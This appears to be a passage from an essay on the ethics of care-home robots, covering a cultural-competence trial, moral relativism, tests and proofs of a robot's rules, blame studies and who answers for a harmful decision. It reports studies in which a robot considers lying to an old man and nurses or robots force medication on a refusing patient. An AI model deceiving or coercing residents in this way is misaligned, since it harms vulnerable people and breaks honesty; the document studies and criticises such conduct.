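Of the 33 residents who completed the trial, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and 3 as Japanese. Twelve had the full version, 11 the limited version and 10 no robot. Those with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks.

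| | Emotional well-being before, out of 100 | Emotional well-being after |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| Limited version | 74.2 | 74.9 |
| No robot | 82.8 | 67.6 |

The difference between the full version and no robot was statistically significant, but most of it came from the drop among the ten people without one. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been disappointed not to get a robot. The full version had no statistically significant advantage over the limited one, and residents rated the two almost equally for cultural competence, at 22.4 and 21.3 out of 28. The trial therefore gives some evidence for the benefit of having a robot to talk to, but little for the benefit of giving it cultural knowledge. It could have missed a small benefit, because groups of 11 and 12 are too small to detect one reliably.

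CARESSES mostly adapted the robot's manners and conversation. The researchers left out medicine reminders because of ethical concerns, so no refusal like Mr Zhou's came up in the trial.

### When a profile becomes a stereotype

Guessing that an Englishman likes football does little harm, because he can say that he doesn't. Guessing that Mr Zhou wants his daughter to decide about his medicine is more serious. He may have lived in Manchester for fifty years, or have left Shanghai partly to get away from his family. Guessing that he doesn't want her to decide is no safer, because migration can strengthen people's belief in putting the family first, according to *The centrality of "family first" among Chinese migrants*.

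A robot that starts from a profile also needs a rule for when to abandon it. One simple rule treats the profile as if it were a number of earlier answers from the resident:

estimate = (*k* × profile + answers for the family) / (*k* + all answers)

Suppose the profile gives a 70% chance that a Chinese resident wants the family to decide, and the programmer makes it count as much as ten answers (*k* = 10). Mr Zhou then says on three occasions that he wants to decide for himself. The estimate falls only to 7 / 13, or 54%, so the robot still defers to his daughter. With *k* = 2, it would fall to 28%. This averaging is reasonable for choosing music, but one clear statement from a lucid man about his own treatment should replace the profile.

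The usual way of scoring a model rewards stereotypes, so better data about a country won't necessarily help. If 70% of people in a group want the family to decide, a model that always predicts "family" will be right 70% of the time. A model that reproduces the real mixture, predicting "family" at random in 70% of cases, will be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, observed this kind of flattening in six language models. They trained the models on survey answers from 14 countries, then had them answer as people with a given nationality, age, sex and education. Training brought the models' answers closer to real people's, but it also made simulated people from different countries answer more alike. On a measure of how much people from different countries differ, where 0 means that everyone gives the same answer, real people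 scored 37.9. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and less than 11 afterwards.

Telling a model which country to imitate has a similar drawback. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that the answers don't move far enough towards that country's average and vary much less than real people's. It proposes simulating a population from the spread of values in survey data. This could help a company estimate how many residents might object to a new rule, but the robot couldn't use it to determine whether Mr Zhou is one of them.

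### Relativism and the search for a common core

According to moral relativism, moral judgements are true only relative to a society or an individual. On the social version, the robot acts rightly if it follows local norms, whether in Shanghai or Leeds. Relativism doesn't rule out putting one company's morals in every care home, although it appeals to people who want to avoid this. The company's own society might approve of exporting its morals. Relativism also doesn't determine whose norms apply when Mr Zhou, his daughter and the nurse grew up in three different societies.

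Relativism also makes it hard to object to a ward where everyone accepts hiding tablets in residents' food. A relativist can reply that communities often criticise their customs by standards they already hold, as the doctor who described the 97-year-old's painful death may have been doing. Surveys like the Moral Machine can't settle whether relativism is true, since people can disagree about a question that has a right answer.

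Anderson and Anderson reject relativism because they think ethicists agree about many particular cases, and they would keep machines out of cases where ethicists disagree. They add that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. GenEth can help locate disagreements between ethicists. If ethicists in Leeds and Shanghai gave opposite verdicts on Mr Zhou's case, the program could show whether they had named different features, scored the same features differently or given them different weights.

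The robot would then leave Mr Zhou's case to the nurse. This is sensible but not neutral, because Mr Zhou goes without his tablet until the nurse arrives, which is the outcome he wanted and his daughter didn't. The nurse will also probably follow local custom.

A common compromise is to fix a core of rules and let the others vary locally. The core might forbid the robot to drug anyone secretly, or to make residents wait longer because of their nationality. Local people would choose the greetings and decide who is told about a refusal. Choosing the core is difficult, and worldwide agreement isn't a sufficient test, because people in most countries prefer to spare the young, a kind of preference the German commission ruled out.

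Critics object that the core itself tends to be parochial. *Reconsidering autonomy* traces Beauchamp and Childress's definition of autonomy to Kant. That definition describes an individual who chooses a plan and acts on it, and mentions nobody else. Zhao and colleagues argue that it overlooks the Chinese understanding of the family as a single decision-making unit.

*The centrality of "family first"* sets out the Confucian ideas behind this. Western thought tends to relate the individual directly to society, while the Confucian tradition places the family between them. Filial piety (*xiao*) obliges children to care for their parents. Together with righteousness (*yi*) and ritual propriety (*li*), it defines who belongs to the family, so a stepchild who fulfils these duties can count as a member. From this point of view, the choice belongs to Mr Zhou's family rather than to him alone, and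 his daughter is doing her duty by taking part in it. A robot that ignores her treats her as an outsider.

Psychology doesn't offer a culturally neutral list of values. Moral foundations theory holds that people everywhere draw on care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, but emphasise them differently. According to *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), people outside Western, industrialised societies endorse purity more. Researchers usually group care and fairness together and the other three together, but *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that this grouping is not stable across cultures and may reflect Western ways of measuring morality.

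The charge of parochialism is convincing against one definition of autonomy, but less convincing against the idea that a lucid patient deserves some protection. The 97-year-old who refused the breathing tube belonged to the same culture as the people who overruled him. *Who defines good and bad?* draws on Eastern culture to look for limits on what families may decide. Supporters of relational autonomy, the idea that people make choices through their relationships, also try to consider both the patient and the family. *Patient Participation in Decision‐Making During Nursing Care* describes a family-centred model that Chinese researchers proposed as an alternative to Western-style shared decision-making.

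A home could ask all residents, when they move in, who should be told about a refusal and who should make the final decision. Mr Zhou could then name his daughter. This would probably satisfy most families, although a strict Confucian might object that asking him alone already treats him as the person who decides. He may answer differently if his daughter is beside him, so the home has to choose whether to ask her to leave the room.

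## Testing the robot's judgement and deciding who answers for it

A home can easily check whether the robot follows Mr Zhou's recorded choice about who decides on his medicine, but it is harder to check whether the robot judges well when no record covers the case. Researchers have compared machines' verdicts with those of ethicists, proved that a program follows its priorities, and asked people what they think of robots' decisions. A robot could do well on all of these tests and still harm someone, so the home also has to decide in advance who will answer for it.

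### Agreement with ethicists

The Ethical Turing Test adapts Alan Turing's 1950 test of machine intelligence. A machine passes if enough of its choices in dilemmas match an ethicist's. Anderson and Anderson used the test to evaluate the principles that GenEth had derived from cases. Five ethicists answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

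The five ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of their 140 answers (88%), and a majority agreed with it on every question. But one of them was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%), and the most sceptical of them agreed in 75% of theirs.

About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. The program builds each principle to fit those cases, so it was bound to give the project's verdict on them. These questions test whether other ethicists share the project's views. Only the remaining 11 or so test whether the principles work in new cases, and the 88% combines both kinds of question.

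The ethicists disagreed most about whether a carer should try again to change a patient's mind or accept the refusal, which is the choice the ward robot faces with Mr Hale. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to use a machine for such a sensitive choice. They also think the ethicists would agree more if the questions were reworded to bring out the ethical features. They probably would, but partly because they would be told what to consider, whereas the robot has to pick out those features itself on the ward.

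Even complete agreement wouldn't prove a principle correct. A panel of the palliative care staff whom Zhao and colleagues interviewed in China might agree unanimously that Mr Zhou's daughter should decide, while a panel in Leeds might agree unanimously that he should. Unless relativism is true, at least one panel would be wrong. Every disagreement also counts equally in the percentage, although a wrong answer about a heart drug matters far more than one about a laxative.

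### Proving that a robot follows its rules

Staged trials can easily miss a rare fault. If the robot wrongly presses a resident in one of every 100 refusals, there is a 60% chance that it will complete 50 trials without making this mistake (0.99 to the power of 50). The team would need about 300 trials to reduce that chance to 5%.

Formal verification doesn't depend on a sample. Dennis and colleagues applied a form of it, called model checking, to their version of the consequence engine. In model checking, one program works through every path that another program could take and looks for any that break a stated property.

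Their model was a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot and two humans started along one side. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The researchers proved that the robot always reached its goal. They couldn't prove that no human ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. But they did prove that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, it would never come to believe that the human had fallen in.

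This property held for both humans. But when the researchers calculated probabilities for the same model, one human never fell and the other fell in 72% of runs. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the safe square nearest its goal, and from there the hole blocked its way to the second human. The proof covers only humans the robot can reach, and its first move had put one of them out of reach. Similarly, a ward robot could be proved to help everyone it can get to in time, yet spend the morning parked too far down the corridor to help Mrs Lind.

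Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, or the robot in a collision. That makes 65,536 possible sets of predictions. Across all of them, the engine never selected an action that put a human in the hole unless every other action would have done so too.

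So the engine reliably applied the priorities its programmers gave it. If they had put the robot's safety above the human's, a model checker could have proved just as conclusively that the robot would save itself first. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to decide the priorities outside the system, and that their engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. The proofs also assume that the engine's predictions are correct. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a resident will stop at the edge of a step, the engine can let her fall even though it follows its rules correctly.

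On the ward, a team could use this method to prove that the robot never gives a third reminder to a resident whom the nurse has recorded as competent. The proof would be useful, but it would still hold if the record were a month out of date. The method also does not test whether the rule itself is right, since a home that wanted ten reminders could use it to prove that its robot always gave them.

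### How people judge a care robot

In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018), 30 students talked to Immanuel, a humanoid robot head that an experimenter secretly controlled. Immanuel told them about dilemmas that other robots had faced. One robot looked after an old man with a weak heart who resisted exercise and healthy food. It considered telling him, falsely, that it would end up in the junkyard if it failed to motivate him.

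Sixteen students thought the robot should lie and 14 thought it shouldn't. They then heard what it had done and rated how much blame it deserved. The table gives the median ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, for all four dilemmas.

| Option that the researchers call utilitarian | Blame | Alternative | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie to improve the man's health | 35 | Don't lie | 10 |
| Let a child watch a film that the parent has forbidden | 80 | Forbid the film | 0 |
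| Give a cashier's mistaken €10 to an orphanage | 70 | Return the money | 0 |
| Divert a train, killing one miner to save four | 30 | Let the train run on | 50 |

The difference for the lie was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making four comparisons. Students who defended the lie mostly said it was useful. Others said the man was responsible for his own health, or that lying would betray his trust.

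Wächter and Lindner added up the medians and got 215 for a robot that always took the utilitarian option and 60 for one that followed familiar rules such as not lying. They conclude that rules or ranked values suit companion robots better than utilitarian calculation. Their conclusion depends on what they count as utilitarian, since a utilitarian might well return the €10 so that the cashier doesn't have to make up the loss. The study also can't show how an old man with a weak heart would feel about the lie, because the students were aged 19 to 32.

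The experiments closest to the ward robot's problem concern a patient who refuses medicine. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023) wrote a story set in 2035 in which a doctor tells a nurse to make sure a patient takes a drug. The patient refuses. The nurse, either a human or a robot, has information suggesting that the drug isn't absolutely necessary, and either gives it by force or accepts the refusal.

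In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish library rated the nurse's conduct on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated forced medication about a point lower when a robot did it than when a human did. When the nurse accepted the refusal, they rated robot and human nurses about equally. In the American and Japanese blame studies, by contrast, people blamed a robot more than a human for doing nothing.

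In three larger experiments, people again gave harsher ratings to a robot that used force. This held whether the story called the nurse competent or incompetent, whether the patient lived or died, and whether the doctor was a human or an AI. People made one exception for humans, preferring by about a third of a point that an incompetent human nurse obey the doctor, but they still wanted an incompetent robot to respect the refusal.

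In some versions of the story, the patient died the next day of a sudden illness, with no stated connection to the medicine. People rated the nurse's decision lower in those versions, even though the decision was the same. If Mr Hale fell ill the day after the robot accepted his refusal, his relatives might also judge the robot's decision more harshly.

Laakasuo and colleagues cite an earlier study by Vanderelst and Willems in which people's ratings of a care robot depended on whether it repeated its request or used force, and on how ill the patient was. Designers therefore can't infer how many reminders are acceptable from people's approval of one extreme case, such as forcing a drug on someone. Popular approval, like the ethicists' approval, doesn't prove that a decision is correct, but a care home would be unwise to install a robot whose decisions most residents find repugnant.

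### The case against moral machines

Some critics think better tests would not address the main problem. Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, argues that people should keep robots out of roles that require moral competence, where there is no single correct answer and someone has to understand the social situation. These roles include caring for old people and minding children, and even a robot bartender might have to decide whom to stop serving.

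Sharkey points out that so-called ethical robots work only in narrow settings and that their programmers have effectively made the choices for them. The robot that keeps others out of a hole would be better described as safe, and the Andersons' systems as tools for reminding patients. Robots have no living body and can't feel pain or guilt, feelings that may be part of why people care about one another. Calling such machines ethical encourages people to put them in charge of decisions and then deny responsibility for the results.

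The complaint about narrowness is somewhat weaker than it was in 2017, because a language model can now respond to Mr Hale's coat without anyone having programmed it to. This ability also makes the warning about responsibility more pressing, since staff are more likely to stop thinking about refusals if the robot usually seems to handle them well. Sharkey also doubts that developers will find their machines' limitations by testing, because they have more interest in showing the strengths, which is a good reason to have somebody else run the tests.

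Aimee van Wynsberghe, whose design method concerns the ethics of people rather than machines, has made a different case against building moral machines. *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) criticises each of the usual reasons for building them.

| Reason for building them | Reply |
|---|---|
| Robots will inevitably face moral situations | A machine can work in a moral situation without having a moral role |
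| They will prevent harm | Guards make lawnmowers safe, and nobody needs a moral lawnmower |
| Robots are too complex to predict | AlphaGo is unpredictable too, but does no harm because it only plays Go |
| They will increase public trust | It is inconsistent to expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy |
| They will refuse immoral requests | It is often unclear what counts as misuse, such as when an old person asks for a fourth glass of wine |
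| They will reason better than people | There is no agreed standard of moral truth, and people who hand over moral decisions may get worse at making them |
| Building them will teach us about morality | Emotion and circumstance shape human moral judgement, so programming ethical theories won't explain it |

The reply about moral roles is the most important for a care home. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins observe that a therapy dog works among vulnerable people, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls, alerts the operator when a caller may be having a heart attack, and the operator decides what to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins conclude that supporters of moral machines should have to justify them, and that policymakers should meanwhile suspend sales of robots that claim to reason ethically.

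### What happens on the ward anyway

Eight researchers each answered this critique in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019). The Andersons argue that developers are already building machines that act on their own, and that what those machines do matters ethically whether or not anyone calls them moral. Fabio Fossa adds that if a task takes moral judgement when a person does it, automating the task also hands over some of that judgement. *Making moral machines* also concludes that there are strong reasons to continue developing such machines responsibly.

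These supporters don't want robots to decide everything. Adam Poulsen would let a care robot make ethical decisions only in situations its designers had defined beforehand. Alan Winfield, who built the robot that rescues others from the hole, treats it as a scientific experiment and remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

The critics are right about most refusals on the ward. The robot can refer them to the nurse, as Corti sends its warnings to the operator, and Mr Hale's diuretic can usually wait until the nurse is free. The critics' case is weaker when Mrs Lind rings while the robot is with Mr Hale and every nurse is busy. Whether the robot goes to her, stays with him or stands still, it affects someone. A home can avoid the problem entirely only by keeping the robot off the ward, but then the bell goes unanswered if nobody else is free.

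Even so, this doesn't show that the robot has to weigh moral considerations itself. Staff could give it a fixed rule to alert a human and go to the bell, which would make it an implicit moral agent. The case for an explicit moral agent depends on how often such rules go wrong. A home could find out by starting with fixed rules and recording each time staff had to correct the robot. If corrections are rare, the robot doesn't need anything more elaborate.

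### Who answers for a harmful decision

Both sides agree that the robot isn't to blame. The Andersons hold that machines lack the qualities that make people morally responsible, and want the blame to fall on the designers and builders. Sharkey also holds responsible those who decide to use the machine, and cites D. G. Johnson's example of a landmine. The landmine is there because people made and laid it, though they may be far away when it goes off.

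Laakasuo and colleagues read the story of forced medication to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, who might live with such a robot. Two thirds thought the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer was responsible. Many were unsure who should ultimately answer for the forced medication, though they were adamant that it wasn't the robot.

Saying "the humans are responsible" doesn't help a family much unless somebody specifies which humans. Suppose Mr Hale refuses his diuretic for a third day. The robot assigns a moral score of 0.30 to accepting his refusal and 0.26 to calling the nurse, so it accepts, and by evening he is in hospital with fluid on his lungs. The scores could be wrong for several reasons, and who is responsible depends on the reason.

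| What the investigation finds | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|
| The harm score for a third missed dose was too low | The clinician who approved the score |
| The weights let a small gain in autonomy outweigh a serious harm | The manager who approved the weights |
| Mr Hale was feverish, but his record still listed him as competent | Whoever was in charge of keeping the record current |
| The robot misheard him | The supplier, and the home if it skipped the hearing tests |
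| The robot did send a message, but the nurse had 14 others to read | The manager who set the staffing and the message limits |

More than one of these could be true at once, and each person could then blame the next. The home should therefore name the person responsible for each job before the robot starts work, and make one senior manager answerable for the decision to use it at all. The nurse shouldn't become responsible for a decision merely because the robot sent a message, because a person can fairly answer for a decision only if they had the time, information and authority to change it. Legal liability is separate and depends on the country's law and the home's contracts.

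### Records, explanations and handovers

Nobody could fill in that table from memory, so the robot should record, for each decision, how it assessed the situation, which options it considered, their scores, any override that applied, the software version, whom it told and when they replied. The log will contain details of people's health, so the home needs to limit who can read it and how long the log is kept.

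A good log lets an engineer rerun the decision with one fact changed. If the robot calls the nurse when it knows about the fever, the competence record made the difference. Such a rerun is better evidence than an explanation a language model writes afterwards. Reviewers should first read a case without being told how it ended, since Laakasuo and colleagues found that a later death made people judge the earlier decision more harshly.

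Residents need a much shorter explanation. The robot could tell Mr Hale, "You've said no three days running, so I'm letting the nurse know. You can still refuse." That gives him the reason and makes the message sound less like a threat. He should also be able to ask to speak to a person. Some of the Finnish residents said they could at least ask a human nurse for reasons. One 73-year-old woman pointed out that a nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant.

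A handover to a person is complete only when that person has accepted it. The robot's message should include the drug, the number of doses missed, what Mr Hale said, how soon the delay becomes dangerous and what the robot will do in the meantime. If nobody accepts the message within a set time, the robot should try someone else. It also has to limit its messages to what staff have time to read. Fifteen refusals at two minutes each would take half an hour of the nurse's morning.

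### An acceptance checklist for the ward robot

The numbers below are illustrative, and someone who doesn't work for the developer should run the checks.

| Before the robot starts work | Evidence the home should ask for |
|---|---|
| It judges new cases acceptably | Nurses and residents who had no part in writing its rules judge 40 unseen cases, and the home resolves every serious disagreement |
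| It accepts a competent resident's refusal | A proof that the software never allows a third reminder, and 300 staged refusals without a mistake |
| It doesn't leave emergencies waiting | Every test bell reaches a member of staff at once, including while the robot is busy |
| It doesn't deceive residents | Testers try to get it to use false threats or claim to have feelings |
| It treats residents equally | Its decisions stay the same when testers change only a resident's name, accent or language |
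| It hands decisions over properly | Staff accept urgent test messages within two minutes, or the robot contacts someone else |
| Its decisions can be traced | An investigator reconstructs ten decisions from the log alone |
| People have agreed to answer for it | A signed list names who is in charge of the scores, weights, records, staffing and the decision to use the robot |
| Staff can manage without it | Any care worker can stop it, and the ward completes a medicine round with it switched off |
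| The approval can expire | The home repeats the relevant checks after every update, and whenever the robot moves to another ward |
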